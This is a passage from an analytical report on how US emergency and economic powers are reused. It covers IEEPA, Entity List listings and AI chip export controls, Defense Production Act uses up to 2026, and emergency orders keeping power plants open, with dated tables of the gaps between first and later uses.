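The other nine are censored cases: Panama, South Africa, Haiti, Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire, Burundi and Zimbabwe. Some have had little time to return to the list. The emergency over Panama ended in 1990, but Biden ended the one over Zimbabwe only in March 2024. The final share will probably be higher than 25 per cent, though most of the countries that have left the list have so far stayed off it. Reuse of IEEPA against a particular former target is less certain than its reuse against any target, which is almost certain in any given year.

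### First and second use

The early figures are the ones to compare with those for other powers, because a forecaster usually has to judge a power soon after its first use. These figures depend heavily on how one classifies the Iran orders of 1980 and the export control emergencies of 1983 and 1984. The first row of the table follows the counting rules.

| What counts as a use | First use | Second use | Wait | Further uses within one year | Further uses within five years |
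|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate emergencies | November 14, 1979 | October 14, 1983 | 3 years 11 months | 0 | 2 |
| The same, plus the second Iran declaration | November 14, 1979 | April 17, 1980 | 5 months | 1 | 3 |
| Only sanctions on a new country or group | November 14, 1979 | May 1, 1985 | 5 years 5 months | 0 | 0 |

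## Use against more targets: entity lists and export controls

The Commerce Department used the Entity List a second time 102 days after its first use, whereas almost four years passed between the first and second uses of IEEPA. On February 3, 1997, the department listed one party, Ben Gurion University in Israel, and required a licence to send it computers within a certain range of speeds. On May 16 it added Bharat Electronics, an Indian company, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997). Six weeks later it added nuclear weapons laboratories and other research centres in five countries.

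The department could already tell exporters, "individually or through amendment" of its regulations, that shipments to a particular customer needed a licence, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (1997) explains. The public list and the private "is informed" letter therefore come from the same legal power. *Sites in 5 Countries Identified with Weapons Proliferation* (Odessey, 1997) reports that the list appeared only after years of argument inside the Clinton administration. The State Department did not want to damage relations with the governments concerned, and intelligence agencies did not want to expose their sources.

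### Getting on the list and getting off

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, maintains the Entity List, but a committee decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

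The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The original grounds concerned weapons of mass destruction, and a rule of August 2008 widened them.

For most listed parties, an exporter needs a licence for every item that US export rules cover, including ordinary commercial goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that it will refuse. In practice the effect of a listing has varied a great deal, and it can become much harsher without any change to the list. The bureau's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) reports 3,934 licence applications involving listed Chinese parties between 2018 and 2023, of which officials approved 2,641, or 67 per cent. Many approvals went to suppliers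 of two large companies with more lenient terms. But from April to December 2025 the bureau granted only 16 new licences for listed companies, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

A listed party can ask in writing for removal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's procedures allow no appeal of the committee's decision. In a law review comment, Moloney (2025) argues that the committee should give listed parties fact-based reasons and that the official timetable for removals is unrealistic.

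Removals do happen, usually a few at a time:

- In March 2017 the bureau removed seven parties, all at their own request, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017).
- In January 2025 it removed three Indian entities, and a senior official described the change as an incentive for cooperation.
- In a rule that added 26 entities, it removed two, one because it had dissolved and the other because it had reformed its business practices, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 26 Entities* reports.
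- On November 10, 2025, it removed one Chinese entity and six aliases of another, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025).

### How many parties are on the list

Published counts use different units, so they do not form a single series.

| Date | Number | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 1997 | 1 | listed parties |
| May 1997 | 2 | listed parties |
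| 2018 | 218 | Chinese parties only |
| February 2021 | nearly 1,200 | listed parties, with subsidiaries grouped under parents |
| July 2023 | nearly 2,500 | parties added since 1997, including subsidiaries |
| End of 2023 | 787 | Chinese parties only |
| May 2024 | 2,655 | parties added since 1997 |
| September 2025 | more than 3,400 | listed entities |

The 2021 figure comes from the Belfer Center's *United States Entity List*. The next two worldwide totals come from the bank MUFG's *Higher Friction Geopolitics* (2023) and *Tightening the Noose on Export and Licensing Restrictions* (2024), and the last comes from Kharon, a risk-data company. MUFG left out duplicates, which probably explains part of the apparent jump after May 2024. The Chinese figures are the most useful because the bureau produced both, and they show a rise of 261 per cent in about six years.

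The total has probably stayed close to 3,400. The bureau added 29 entries on October 8, 2025, then none for at least eight months. In November 2026 it listed seven companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based supplier of computing power that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### Huawei

On May 16, 2019, the bureau listed Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and 68 of its affiliates. It had listed ZTE, another large Chinese telecoms company and a rival of Huawei, in March 2016, but soon suspended most of the listing's effect with a temporary licence. It removed ZTE a year later, after the company pleaded guilty to sanctions violations. The Huawei listing was new because the government set out to cut off a company with worldwide operations from American technology and persisted.

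The next listing of other companies came 39 days later, when the bureau added Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, and four related organisations. That gap is not very informative, because another listing was due around then anyway. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) finds that the bureau made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024.

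Within 19 months of listing Huawei, the bureau had extended the list to leading Chinese companies in several industries and had begun to cite human rights as a reason for listing them. It added 46 more Huawei affiliates in August 2019 and another 38 in August 2020. With the original 68, the total was 152, which matches the Belfer Center's count. In October 2019 it listed 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI company SenseTime and the camera maker Hikvision, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

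### Goods made abroad

Huawei could still buy chips made outside the United States, so the bureau turned to the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Most advanced chip factories depend on American tools, so the rule can apply to most advanced chips made abroad.

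The rule dates from 1959. On May 15, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a version aimed at Huawei, covering chips that the company had designed and foreign factories had made with American tools. On August 17, it dropped the requirement that Huawei design the chips. According to the bureau, the wider version covered so many goods that suppliers applied for licences to sell Huawei office furniture and exercise equipment. The August change counts as an amendment because the target and purpose were the same.

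The first separate reuse came on February 24, 2022, when the bureau applied the rule to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. On October 7, 2022, it applied the rule to advanced computing chips and supercomputers bound for China, 29 months after writing it for one company.

The consequences take years to appear. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million in foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

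### Companies that listed parties own

Until 2025, the restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless the bureau had listed it too. On September 29, 2025, the bureau extended them to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties hold a combined stake of at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that this affiliates rule covered 20,000 companies in China alone, about six times the number named on the entire list.

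The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. China retaliated, the two presidents met in South Korea, and on November 10 the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027, after which the rule will return unless the bureau acts again. China matched the extension by suspending its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

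### Letters to chip makers

The bureau can send an "is informed" letter without a committee vote. In September 2020 it used one to tell American suppliers that exports to SMIC needed a licence, about three months before it put SMIC on the Entity List. Around July 2022 it sent letters to the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials about tools for advanced Chinese factories.

The first known letters on AI chips followed later that summer. Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it on August 26, 2022, that it would need a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. AMD, its main American competitor, received a similar notice. The government cited the risk of military use. On October 7, the bureau published a general rule that applied to all exporters of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

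The same sequence then happened again. Between May and July 2023 the government told Nvidia that it also needed licences for some customers elsewhere, including in the Middle East, and a rule issued on October 17 extended the controls to dozens more countries. In November 2024 a government letter stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making certain advanced chips for Chinese customers. Two months later the bureau published a rule requiring chip factories to check who their customers were.

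In all three cases a general rule followed within about six months. A likely reason is that a letter binds only the company that receives it, so its competitors can take the business. The October 2022 rule suggests another reason, which is that the bureau cannot write to every foreign company that might make a similar chip.

The government has instead reversed some of the restrictions it imposed by letter. In April 2025 it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. In July it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, although the bureau's annual report lists the requirement among the bureau's achievements. In May 2025 the bureau sent letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then withdrew the restriction in early July during trade talks. Such letters are easier to reverse than a published rule, which makes them convenient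 in a negotiation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export controls on an AI developer's models.

### Remote access to chips

The controls on AI chips applied to shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, 2026, restricts such rentals. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau.

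Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's work between sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

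The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally repeals most of the Biden administration's January 2025 framework for worldwide chip licensing, including a planned control on AI model weights. The bureau had never enforced the framework.

The remote-access control is better counted as a novel use because it restricts a service as well as a shipment, although the bureau calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". Some in Congress had thought this step needed new legislation. The House passed a bill to cover remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The bureau instead acted under the 2018 export control law, without the usual advance notice and comment (Johnson, *Commerce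 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

### More violations or more use?

A longer Entity List could mean that more foreign companies are misbehaving, or that officials are more willing to list them. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Smugglers change names and set up new intermediaries, so the bureau has to keep updating the list. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which the bureau listed in 2019 for trying to buy electronics for Iranian weapons. The bureau amended the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept renaming itself. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also created many new sanctions evaders.

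Counts of violations cannot settle the question because listing a company makes more transactions illegal without a licence. For instance, Bosch's shipments of foreign-made goods to Huawei needed a licence only because of the Huawei listing and the product rule.

The pause that began in October 2025 is better evidence, because additions to the list fell to zero while many companies were still under suspicion. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report, describes more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks but not listed. The committee had approved listing many of them, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but the Commerce Department had not published the decisions. According to people familiar with the matter, the department feared escalating tensions with Beijing.

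Megaspeed's case is similar. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but Commerce did not add it to the Entity List until November 2026. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that even then, the listing cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not allege that any had occurred.

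The pause shows that politics can stop additions, but it doesn't prove that politics caused the earlier growth. Officials also widened the grounds for listing and applied them to kinds of companies they had previously left alone, so the growth is partly real reuse. The number of names overstates that reuse because one decision can add a single university or dozens of shell companies. A reuse rate should therefore count the rules that add names. Officials issued one about every 35 days from 2018 to 2024, or about ten a year.

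### Two other lists

A 1998 law required the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States, but the Pentagon published no list for more than 21 years. It named the first 20 companies in June 2020 and added 11 more in a second list on August 28. That November, Trump banned Americans from investing in the listed companies, which gave the list serious economic consequences for the first time.

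Congress replaced the law in January 2021 with one that covers more kinds of company, so under the counting rules the history starts again. The Pentagon published its first list under the new law in June 2021, expanded it in October 2022, 16 months later, and has kept adding to it into 2026. In response, China banned exports of goods with possible military uses to ten American entities in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

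The other case is Trump's May 2019 emergency order on information technology, which lets the Commerce Department ban transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. This power is separate from the supply-chain risk designation that the Pentagon applied to Anthropic. Apart from Trump's own order against TikTok, the first product ban came on June 20, 2024, when the department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Less than seven months later, on January 14, 2025, the department used the power again, this time against an industry rather than a single supplier, in a rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

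The table gives the dates for each power. The last two rows are censored at December 5, 2026.

| Power and use | First or novel use | Next separate use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, any party | February 3, 1997 | May 16, 1997 | 102 days |
| Entity List, Huawei | May 16, 2019 | June 24, 2019 | 39 days |
| Foreign direct product rule, aimed at one company | May 15, 2020 | February 24, 2022 | 21 months |
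| Military-company list, 1998 law | June 2020 | August 28, 2020 | about 2 months |
| Military-company list, 2021 law | June 2021 | October 2022 | 16 months |
| "Is informed" letters on AI chips | August 26, 2022 | May–July 2023 | 8–11 months |
| General controls on AI chips | October 7, 2022 | October 17, 2023 | 12 months |
| Information-technology power, product bans | June 20, 2024 | January 14, 2025 | 7 months |
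| Affiliates rule | September 29, 2025 | none; suspended since November 10, 2025 | at least 14 months |
| Remote-access control | November 19, 2026 | none | at least 16 days |

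## Use for new purposes: the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act has spread to new purposes, whereas the Entity List grew mainly because officials added names to it. Officials have used the Act's powers for military contracts for decades, and since 2001 presidents have also applied them to gas supplies, ventilators, baby formula and heat pumps. Because military use is routine, the useful measure is the time between new purposes.

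### How the three parts work

Agencies use Title I by attaching a priority rating to a contract. The rated order goes ahead of unrated ones only if the company cannot meet every delivery date. The company must also pass the rating on to its suppliers. Neenan and Nicastro describe two ratings: "DO", which outranks ordinary business, and "DX", which outranks DO and is given to only a few programmes. The act protects companies from liability for complying. Officials cannot use Title I to compel anyone to take a job, and they need Congress's approval to control wages or prices.

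Federal agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), testimony for the Government Accountability Office. Nearly all were for military goods, such as aircraft and ship parts. The total is approximate because the Pentagon estimated its share from the number of prime contracts it awarded. The Department of Homeland Security placed about 1,500 ratings, nearly half of them for disaster recovery supplies.

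Title I also contains an allocation power, which lets the government control how scarce goods, services and facilities are distributed across the market. This power went unused for about three decades, while the other half of Title I was in constant use. A 2019 government report cited by Neenan and Nicastro found that no president had taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War. However, a standing programme that earmarks civilian airliners for military use also relies on the power. In April 2020 the government issued an allocation order for scarce medical supplies, and the order expired in June 2021. Russell found no other allocation order through September 2024.

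Before offering most Title III incentives, such as purchases and subsidies, the president must determine that the product is essential to national defence. Spending more than $50 million on one shortage normally requires an act of Congress, but the president can waive that rule in a national emergency or to prevent a shortage that would severely impair national defence. Presidents have waived it "with some regularity", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

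Title VII lets the government require companies to provide information, and those that refuse face fines of up to $10,000. The Commerce Department uses this power to survey industries. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, which give competing companies some protection from antitrust law while they coordinate production or transport in a crisis.

### Gas for California

On January 19, 2001, his last full day in office, President Bill Clinton used Title I to keep natural gas flowing to a California utility. The state was suffering blackouts, and suppliers feared that the utility could not pay them. The order required them to keep selling to it, and President George W. Bush extended the order into February. Private companies were compelled to supply another private company rather than the government, and that company's customers were mostly households and businesses.

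The next well-known new use after California's energy crisis came 19 years later, in the COVID-19 pandemic, but Neenan and Nicastro list two less publicised ones in between. Agencies gave priority to contracts for hurricane protection in Louisiana in 2013 and disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017. Protection against natural disasters was a new purpose compared with the energy crisis, so the gap was about 12 years. Counting only the best-known cases would overstate it by seven years.

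### Ventilators and masks

On March 18, 2020, President Donald Trump delegated Title I powers over medical supplies to the health secretary. The first use came on March 27, when Trump told the secretary to require General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators. An order concerning the mask manufacturer 3M followed within a week. By September 2021 the government had used Title I for the pandemic at least 73 times, according to a Government Accountability Office count cited by Neenan and Nicastro.

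The government soon used the other two titles as well. In April 2020 the Pentagon used Title III to fund mask production. In August the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up a voluntary agreement under Title VII with companies that made and distributed medical supplies. Russell reports that the agreement came too late to have a meaningful effect, partly because the law imposes minimum waiting periods.

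The orders had mixed results. In *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* (Marine Corps University Press, 2025), Cecire finds that priority ratings, which move a customer's order ahead of others, helped vaccine makers obtain ingredients and machinery. But many rated orders for protective equipment went unfilled because the supply chains ran through countries such as China, which had temporarily banned exports.

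### Infant formula and clean energy

President Joe Biden next extended Title I to infant formula. On May 18, 2022, during a national shortage, he ordered suppliers to fill formula makers' ingredient orders before other customers' orders. The order came just under 26 months after the ventilator order.

Nineteen days later, on June 6, Biden used Title III for clean energy. His determinations covered solar panel parts, heat pumps, building insulation, equipment for producing hydrogen, and grid transformers. They made manufacturers eligible for federal money but did not compel anyone to act. The Energy Department later set aside $250 million to expand heat pump production, as Cecire recounts.

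President Barack Obama's administration had already used Title III for energy, to develop biofuels for military and civilian aircraft. Biden had also issued a determination in March 2022 on minerals for large batteries, which Neenan and Nicastro describe as a finding about renewable energy. If that was the first clean-energy use, it came seven weeks before the formula order instead of 19 days after it. Either way, Biden used the act for two new purposes within about two months.

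Biden next used the act for a new purpose in October 2023, less than 17 months after the June determinations, when he required AI developers to submit reports under Title VII.

### From heat pumps to gas pipelines

Some members of Congress objected to Biden's use of Title III for clean energy. When Trump returned to office, his administration used the same title for fossil fuels. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), Republicans' July 2025 budget law included $1 billion for purchases under the act. The budget law did not specify how to spend the money, but the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind.

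In April 2026, almost four years after Biden's clean-energy determinations, Trump issued a series of his own. One declared natural gas capacity critical to defence. Another covered transformers and transmission lines, which Biden's determinations had also included. The Energy Department then announced several projects:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California
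- up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia
- $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

Roll Call notes that a Republican congressman in a close race joined officials at the pipeline announcement, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. On October 22, Trump added petroleum production and refining to the list of activities essential to defence, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026). The administration said the money would lower fuel prices, but experts interviewed in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) were sceptical.

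The government also seems to have used Title I for energy again. In March 2026, House members discussed an Energy Department order to restart oil production at the Sable Offshore pipeline in California. GovInfo's *Defense Production Act*, an index to congressional proceedings, lists the discussion under the act's heading. The order probably rests on Title I, because it compels production rather than funding it. If so, the government again used Title I to keep energy flowing in California, 25 years after the first time.

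The administration also found a new way to spend Title III money. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service notes that Title III does not explicitly authorise buying shares. Under the counting rules, the purchase is still not a novel use, because the government had already used the act to support rare-earth mining.

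### The June 2026 finding on munitions

On June 11, 2026, Trump sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a memorandum finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). The war with Iran had depleted American stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026).

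The finding's wording matches the condition in Title VII for voluntary agreements. It therefore allowed officials to consult weapons makers and their suppliers about working together, with some protection from antitrust law. It did not compel production or provide money. Headlines that Trump had "invoked" the act were accurate but could easily lead readers to think he had ordered companies to make missiles.

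The finding is also a doubtful example of a new purpose, because Congress passed the act in 1950 to supply a war. Its purpose is new only compared with those of recent voluntary agreements, which covered cargo ships, refuelling vessels and medical supplies. The finding came four years after the clean-energy determinations, but only about two months after the ones on natural gas.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The government did not use the act for any clearly new purpose in the six months from the June finding to early December, although reports in November described talks about the act and the chip designer Nvidia.

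### How "national defense" widened

The legal definition of "national defense" limits how far the act can reach. The 1950 version covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned" with defence. The present version also names energy production, stockpiling and space programmes. Congress made three of the most important additions after the Cold War:

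| Year | What Congress added |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Preparing for and responding to natural disasters and other hazards |
| 2003 | Protecting and restoring critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and help with critical infrastructure abroad |

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) blames this "ever-expanding definition" for letting presidents of both parties subsidise industries they favour. Cecire disagrees, arguing that Congress always meant the act to mobilise the civilian economy and that the narrow military use of later decades, not the recent uses, departed from that purpose. The 1950 act supports him on its original breadth, since it also covered consumer credit, wages and prices. But Congress let those provisions lapse in 1953, so the original breadth is a weak justification for new uses today.

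The dates suggest that amendments made new uses possible but did not trigger them. Congress added disaster preparedness to the definition in 1994, but the first disaster use that Neenan and Nicastro mention dates from 2013, and the pandemic orders came 26 years after the amendment. Congress has not changed the definition since 2009, yet presidents applied the act to a pandemic, infant formula, household heating and AI developers between 2020 and 2023.

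The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, a pending House bill, would set rules for two things presidents have already done. It would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, six years after the ventilator order, and regulate share purchases like those the Pentagon has made.

Energy best shows why amendments matter. Congress added a specific power over energy supplies to Title I in 1975, and the act now designates energy as a strategic and critical material. Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe that, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the act's opening findings also call for greater reliance on renewable sources, including solar and wind. Biden's clean-energy determinations therefore had more support in the text than his infant formula order, which had to rely on general terms.

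The scope of the Defense Production Act depended more on amendments, while the timing of its new uses depended more on events and earlier uses. The effects of events and earlier uses are hard to separate. The pandemic created a need for emergency production, but it also gave officials experience in using the act and led Congress to provide far more money for it.

### Where the money went

Between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, three departments made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion. The Pentagon made 208 of them, the Energy Department 12 and the health department two. The Pentagon also made one loan, of $410 million, to a company that makes vaccines and medicines.

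Russell breaks down the pandemic investments by value and not by number, so the share of the 222 that responded to COVID-19 is unknown. By value, COVID-19 and public health preparedness accounted for about $964 million, or 30 per cent:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon investments in health resources | $208 million |
| Health department investments in health resources | $26 million |
| Pentagon support for companies in financial difficulty because of the pandemic | $730 million |

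Three-quarters of this money therefore went to companies that the pandemic had hurt financially. Only about 7 per cent of all Title III investment went to health resources. Cecire reports that the government redirected money meant for public health to the defence industry, which raised concerns about whether it was following Congress's intent. The purposes presidents announced for the act had moved a long way from weapons, but its spending had moved much less.

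Cecire measures the change by appropriations, bills in Congress that concern the act, and Google searches. Congress put an average of about $85 million a year into the DPA Fund, the main Title III account, from 2013 to 2019, and nearly $1.1 billion in 2020. He also counts about $11 billion appropriated outside the fund, mostly for public health, and assigns it to fiscal year 2022. Bills and searches also rose sharply during the pandemic, and congressional interest later remained above its historical level.

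These figures show growing interest in the act more clearly than growing use. As Cecire acknowledges, appropriations do not show how agencies spent the money, and many bills never pass. Senator Chris Murphy joked in a tweet that he would introduce a bill invoking the act to save the Choco Taco, a discontinued ice cream, which Cecire takes as a sign of how familiar the law had become.

The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Defense Production Act for fiscal year 2027, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The total is more than twice the $13.1 billion that Congress has appropriated for the act since 2020, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

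### Renewals and lapses

The act's expiry dates give lawmakers regular chances to narrow it, but they have usually extended it instead, sometimes for several years and sometimes for a few months. The act lapsed on October 20, 1990, before the Gulf War, and Congress did not renew it until August 17, 1991, after the war had ended. The renewal applied retroactively from the day the act had expired.

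A 2018 law extended the act to September 30, 2025. Congress then missed the deadline, and most of the act lapsed for about six weeks. Three short extensions followed:

| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Stopgap funding law, signed November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defence law, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, signed September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

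The first two dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its February 2026 update. The third is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text of the stopgap, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Both chambers passed the stopgap by large margins, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Most of the act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. Agencies have continued to prepare for its use. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that in early December the Interior Department issued a rule on how it will place priority and allocation orders for energy. Wilful violations are a crime. The rule is not a use of the act, but it allows a second department to issue such orders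 quickly.

The DPA's provisions on voluntary agreements and liability protection have no expiry date, so the power behind Trump's munitions finding would survive a lapse. Some other statutes also let the government prioritise contracts, though Neenan and Nicastro describe the DPA's power as broader.

The DPA Modernization Act would extend the law to September 30, 2031, and restrict Title I to presidentially declared national emergencies and natural disasters, and to public health emergencies. Under current law, the president needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defence, although some orders require further findings. The new condition could disrupt the Pentagon's routine ratings unless a suitable emergency was in force, but presidents can easily declare national emergencies.

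The bill would loosen Title III by removing the need for an act of Congress when spending on one shortage exceeds the threshold, and by raising the amount the fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. But it would also stop the government from using the act to acquire 15 per cent or more of a company, and bar funding for companies in which the president or his close family hold large stakes.

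The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on March 4, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Its sponsor, Davidson, then proposed adding it to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). As of August, no senator had introduced a companion bill.

### Dates for each title

The table treats each power separately and leaves out routine military use. Some gaps are approximate because the sources give only a month or a year.

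| Power | Novel uses | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priority orders | California gas, January 19, 2001; Louisiana hurricane protection, 2013; ventilators, March 27, 2020; infant formula, May 18, 2022 | about 12 years; about 7 years; 26 months |
| Title I, allocation | Medical supplies, April 2020 | no second order by September 2024, so at least 4 years 5 months |
| Title III, funding | Medical supplies, April 2020; clean energy, June 6, 2022; natural gas, April 2026 | 26 months; 46 months |
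| Title VII, voluntary agreements | Medical supplies, August 2020; munitions, June 11, 2026 | 5 years 10 months |
| Title VII, surveys | AI developers, October 2023 | no later novel use identified by December 5, 2026, so at least 37 months |

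## Powers first used after decades, and powers used only once

Officials used IEEPA, the Entity List and the Defense Production Act repeatedly, but a fair test of whether one use leads to another must also include powers that governments used once and then left alone. The cases below were chosen for contrast, so the share that governments reused does not estimate how often emergency powers are reused in general. Where a power has no next use, the wait is censored at December 5, 2026, meaning that it lasted at least until that date.

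| Power | Enacted | First or novel use | Next separate use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 202(c) orders, to keep retiring power plants open | 1935 | May 23, 2025 | May 30, 2025 | Still in use, although a court struck down the first order |
| German trusteeships over energy companies | May 2022, in an amendment to a 1975 law | June 2022 | September 16, 2022 | The state took ownership of Gazprom's business; it kept renewing the Rosneft trusteeship |
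| IEEPA power to take title to foreign assets | 2001 | March 20, 2003 | none known | The Treasury took the money and spent it in Iraq |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | 1988 | February 14, 2022 | none known | The government revoked the emergency after nine days |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | 1952 | September 30, 2025 | none known | The minister suspended the order after 50 days |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations | 2004 | none known | – | – |

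### Emergency orders to power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Department order power plants to run, or grids to connect, during an emergency. The emergency can arise from a jump in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". President Franklin Roosevelt first used the power in 1941, according to e-mc2.gr's *Unpacking Trump's Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a count of 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War.

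From 2000 to 2024 the department used the power in 16 emergencies, including hurricanes, heat waves and the 2003 blackout in the north-east. It did not use the power for any new emergency from 2009 to 2016, but used it for one or two each year from 2020 to 2024. The power was therefore rarely used, but not dormant, when President Donald Trump returned to office.

The new use came on May 23, 2025, when the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close. The owner had planned the closure for years, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved it. A week later the department issued a similar order for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. It added four coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado in December 2025, and one in Florida in June 2026. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that the department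 had never before ordered a plant to keep running past its retirement date. The Congressional Research Service says the grid operators do not appear to have asked for any of these orders, unlike the others issued since 2000.

The number of separate emergencies rose from one in 2024 to nine in 2025 and 14 in the first nine months of 2026. The next table counts individual orders, using the Department of Energy's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025), its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's record of late 2025.

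| Orders | New, 2025 | Renewed or extended, 2025 | New, 2026 to November 30 | Renewed or extended, 2026 to November 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants due to retire | 6 | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| All others | 4 | 5 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 31 | 40 |

The department issued 90 orders in under two years, but it added a plant to those it was keeping open only seven times, and then renewed those orders about every 90 days. It issued most of its new orders in 2026 at the request of utilities and grid operators during bad weather, including 15 for a single winter storm in January. Under the counting rules, the department reused its novel power six times in just over a year, which is still very fast. It added no more plants between June 4 and November 30, 2026.

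The department found a second new use for section 202(c) on January 24, 2026, when it authorised the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites, which normally run only when the site loses power. Two days later it gave similar authority to grid operators in other states. Those orders all concerned one storm, so the first clearly separate reuse came on May 18, less than four months later, when PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, feared a shortage.

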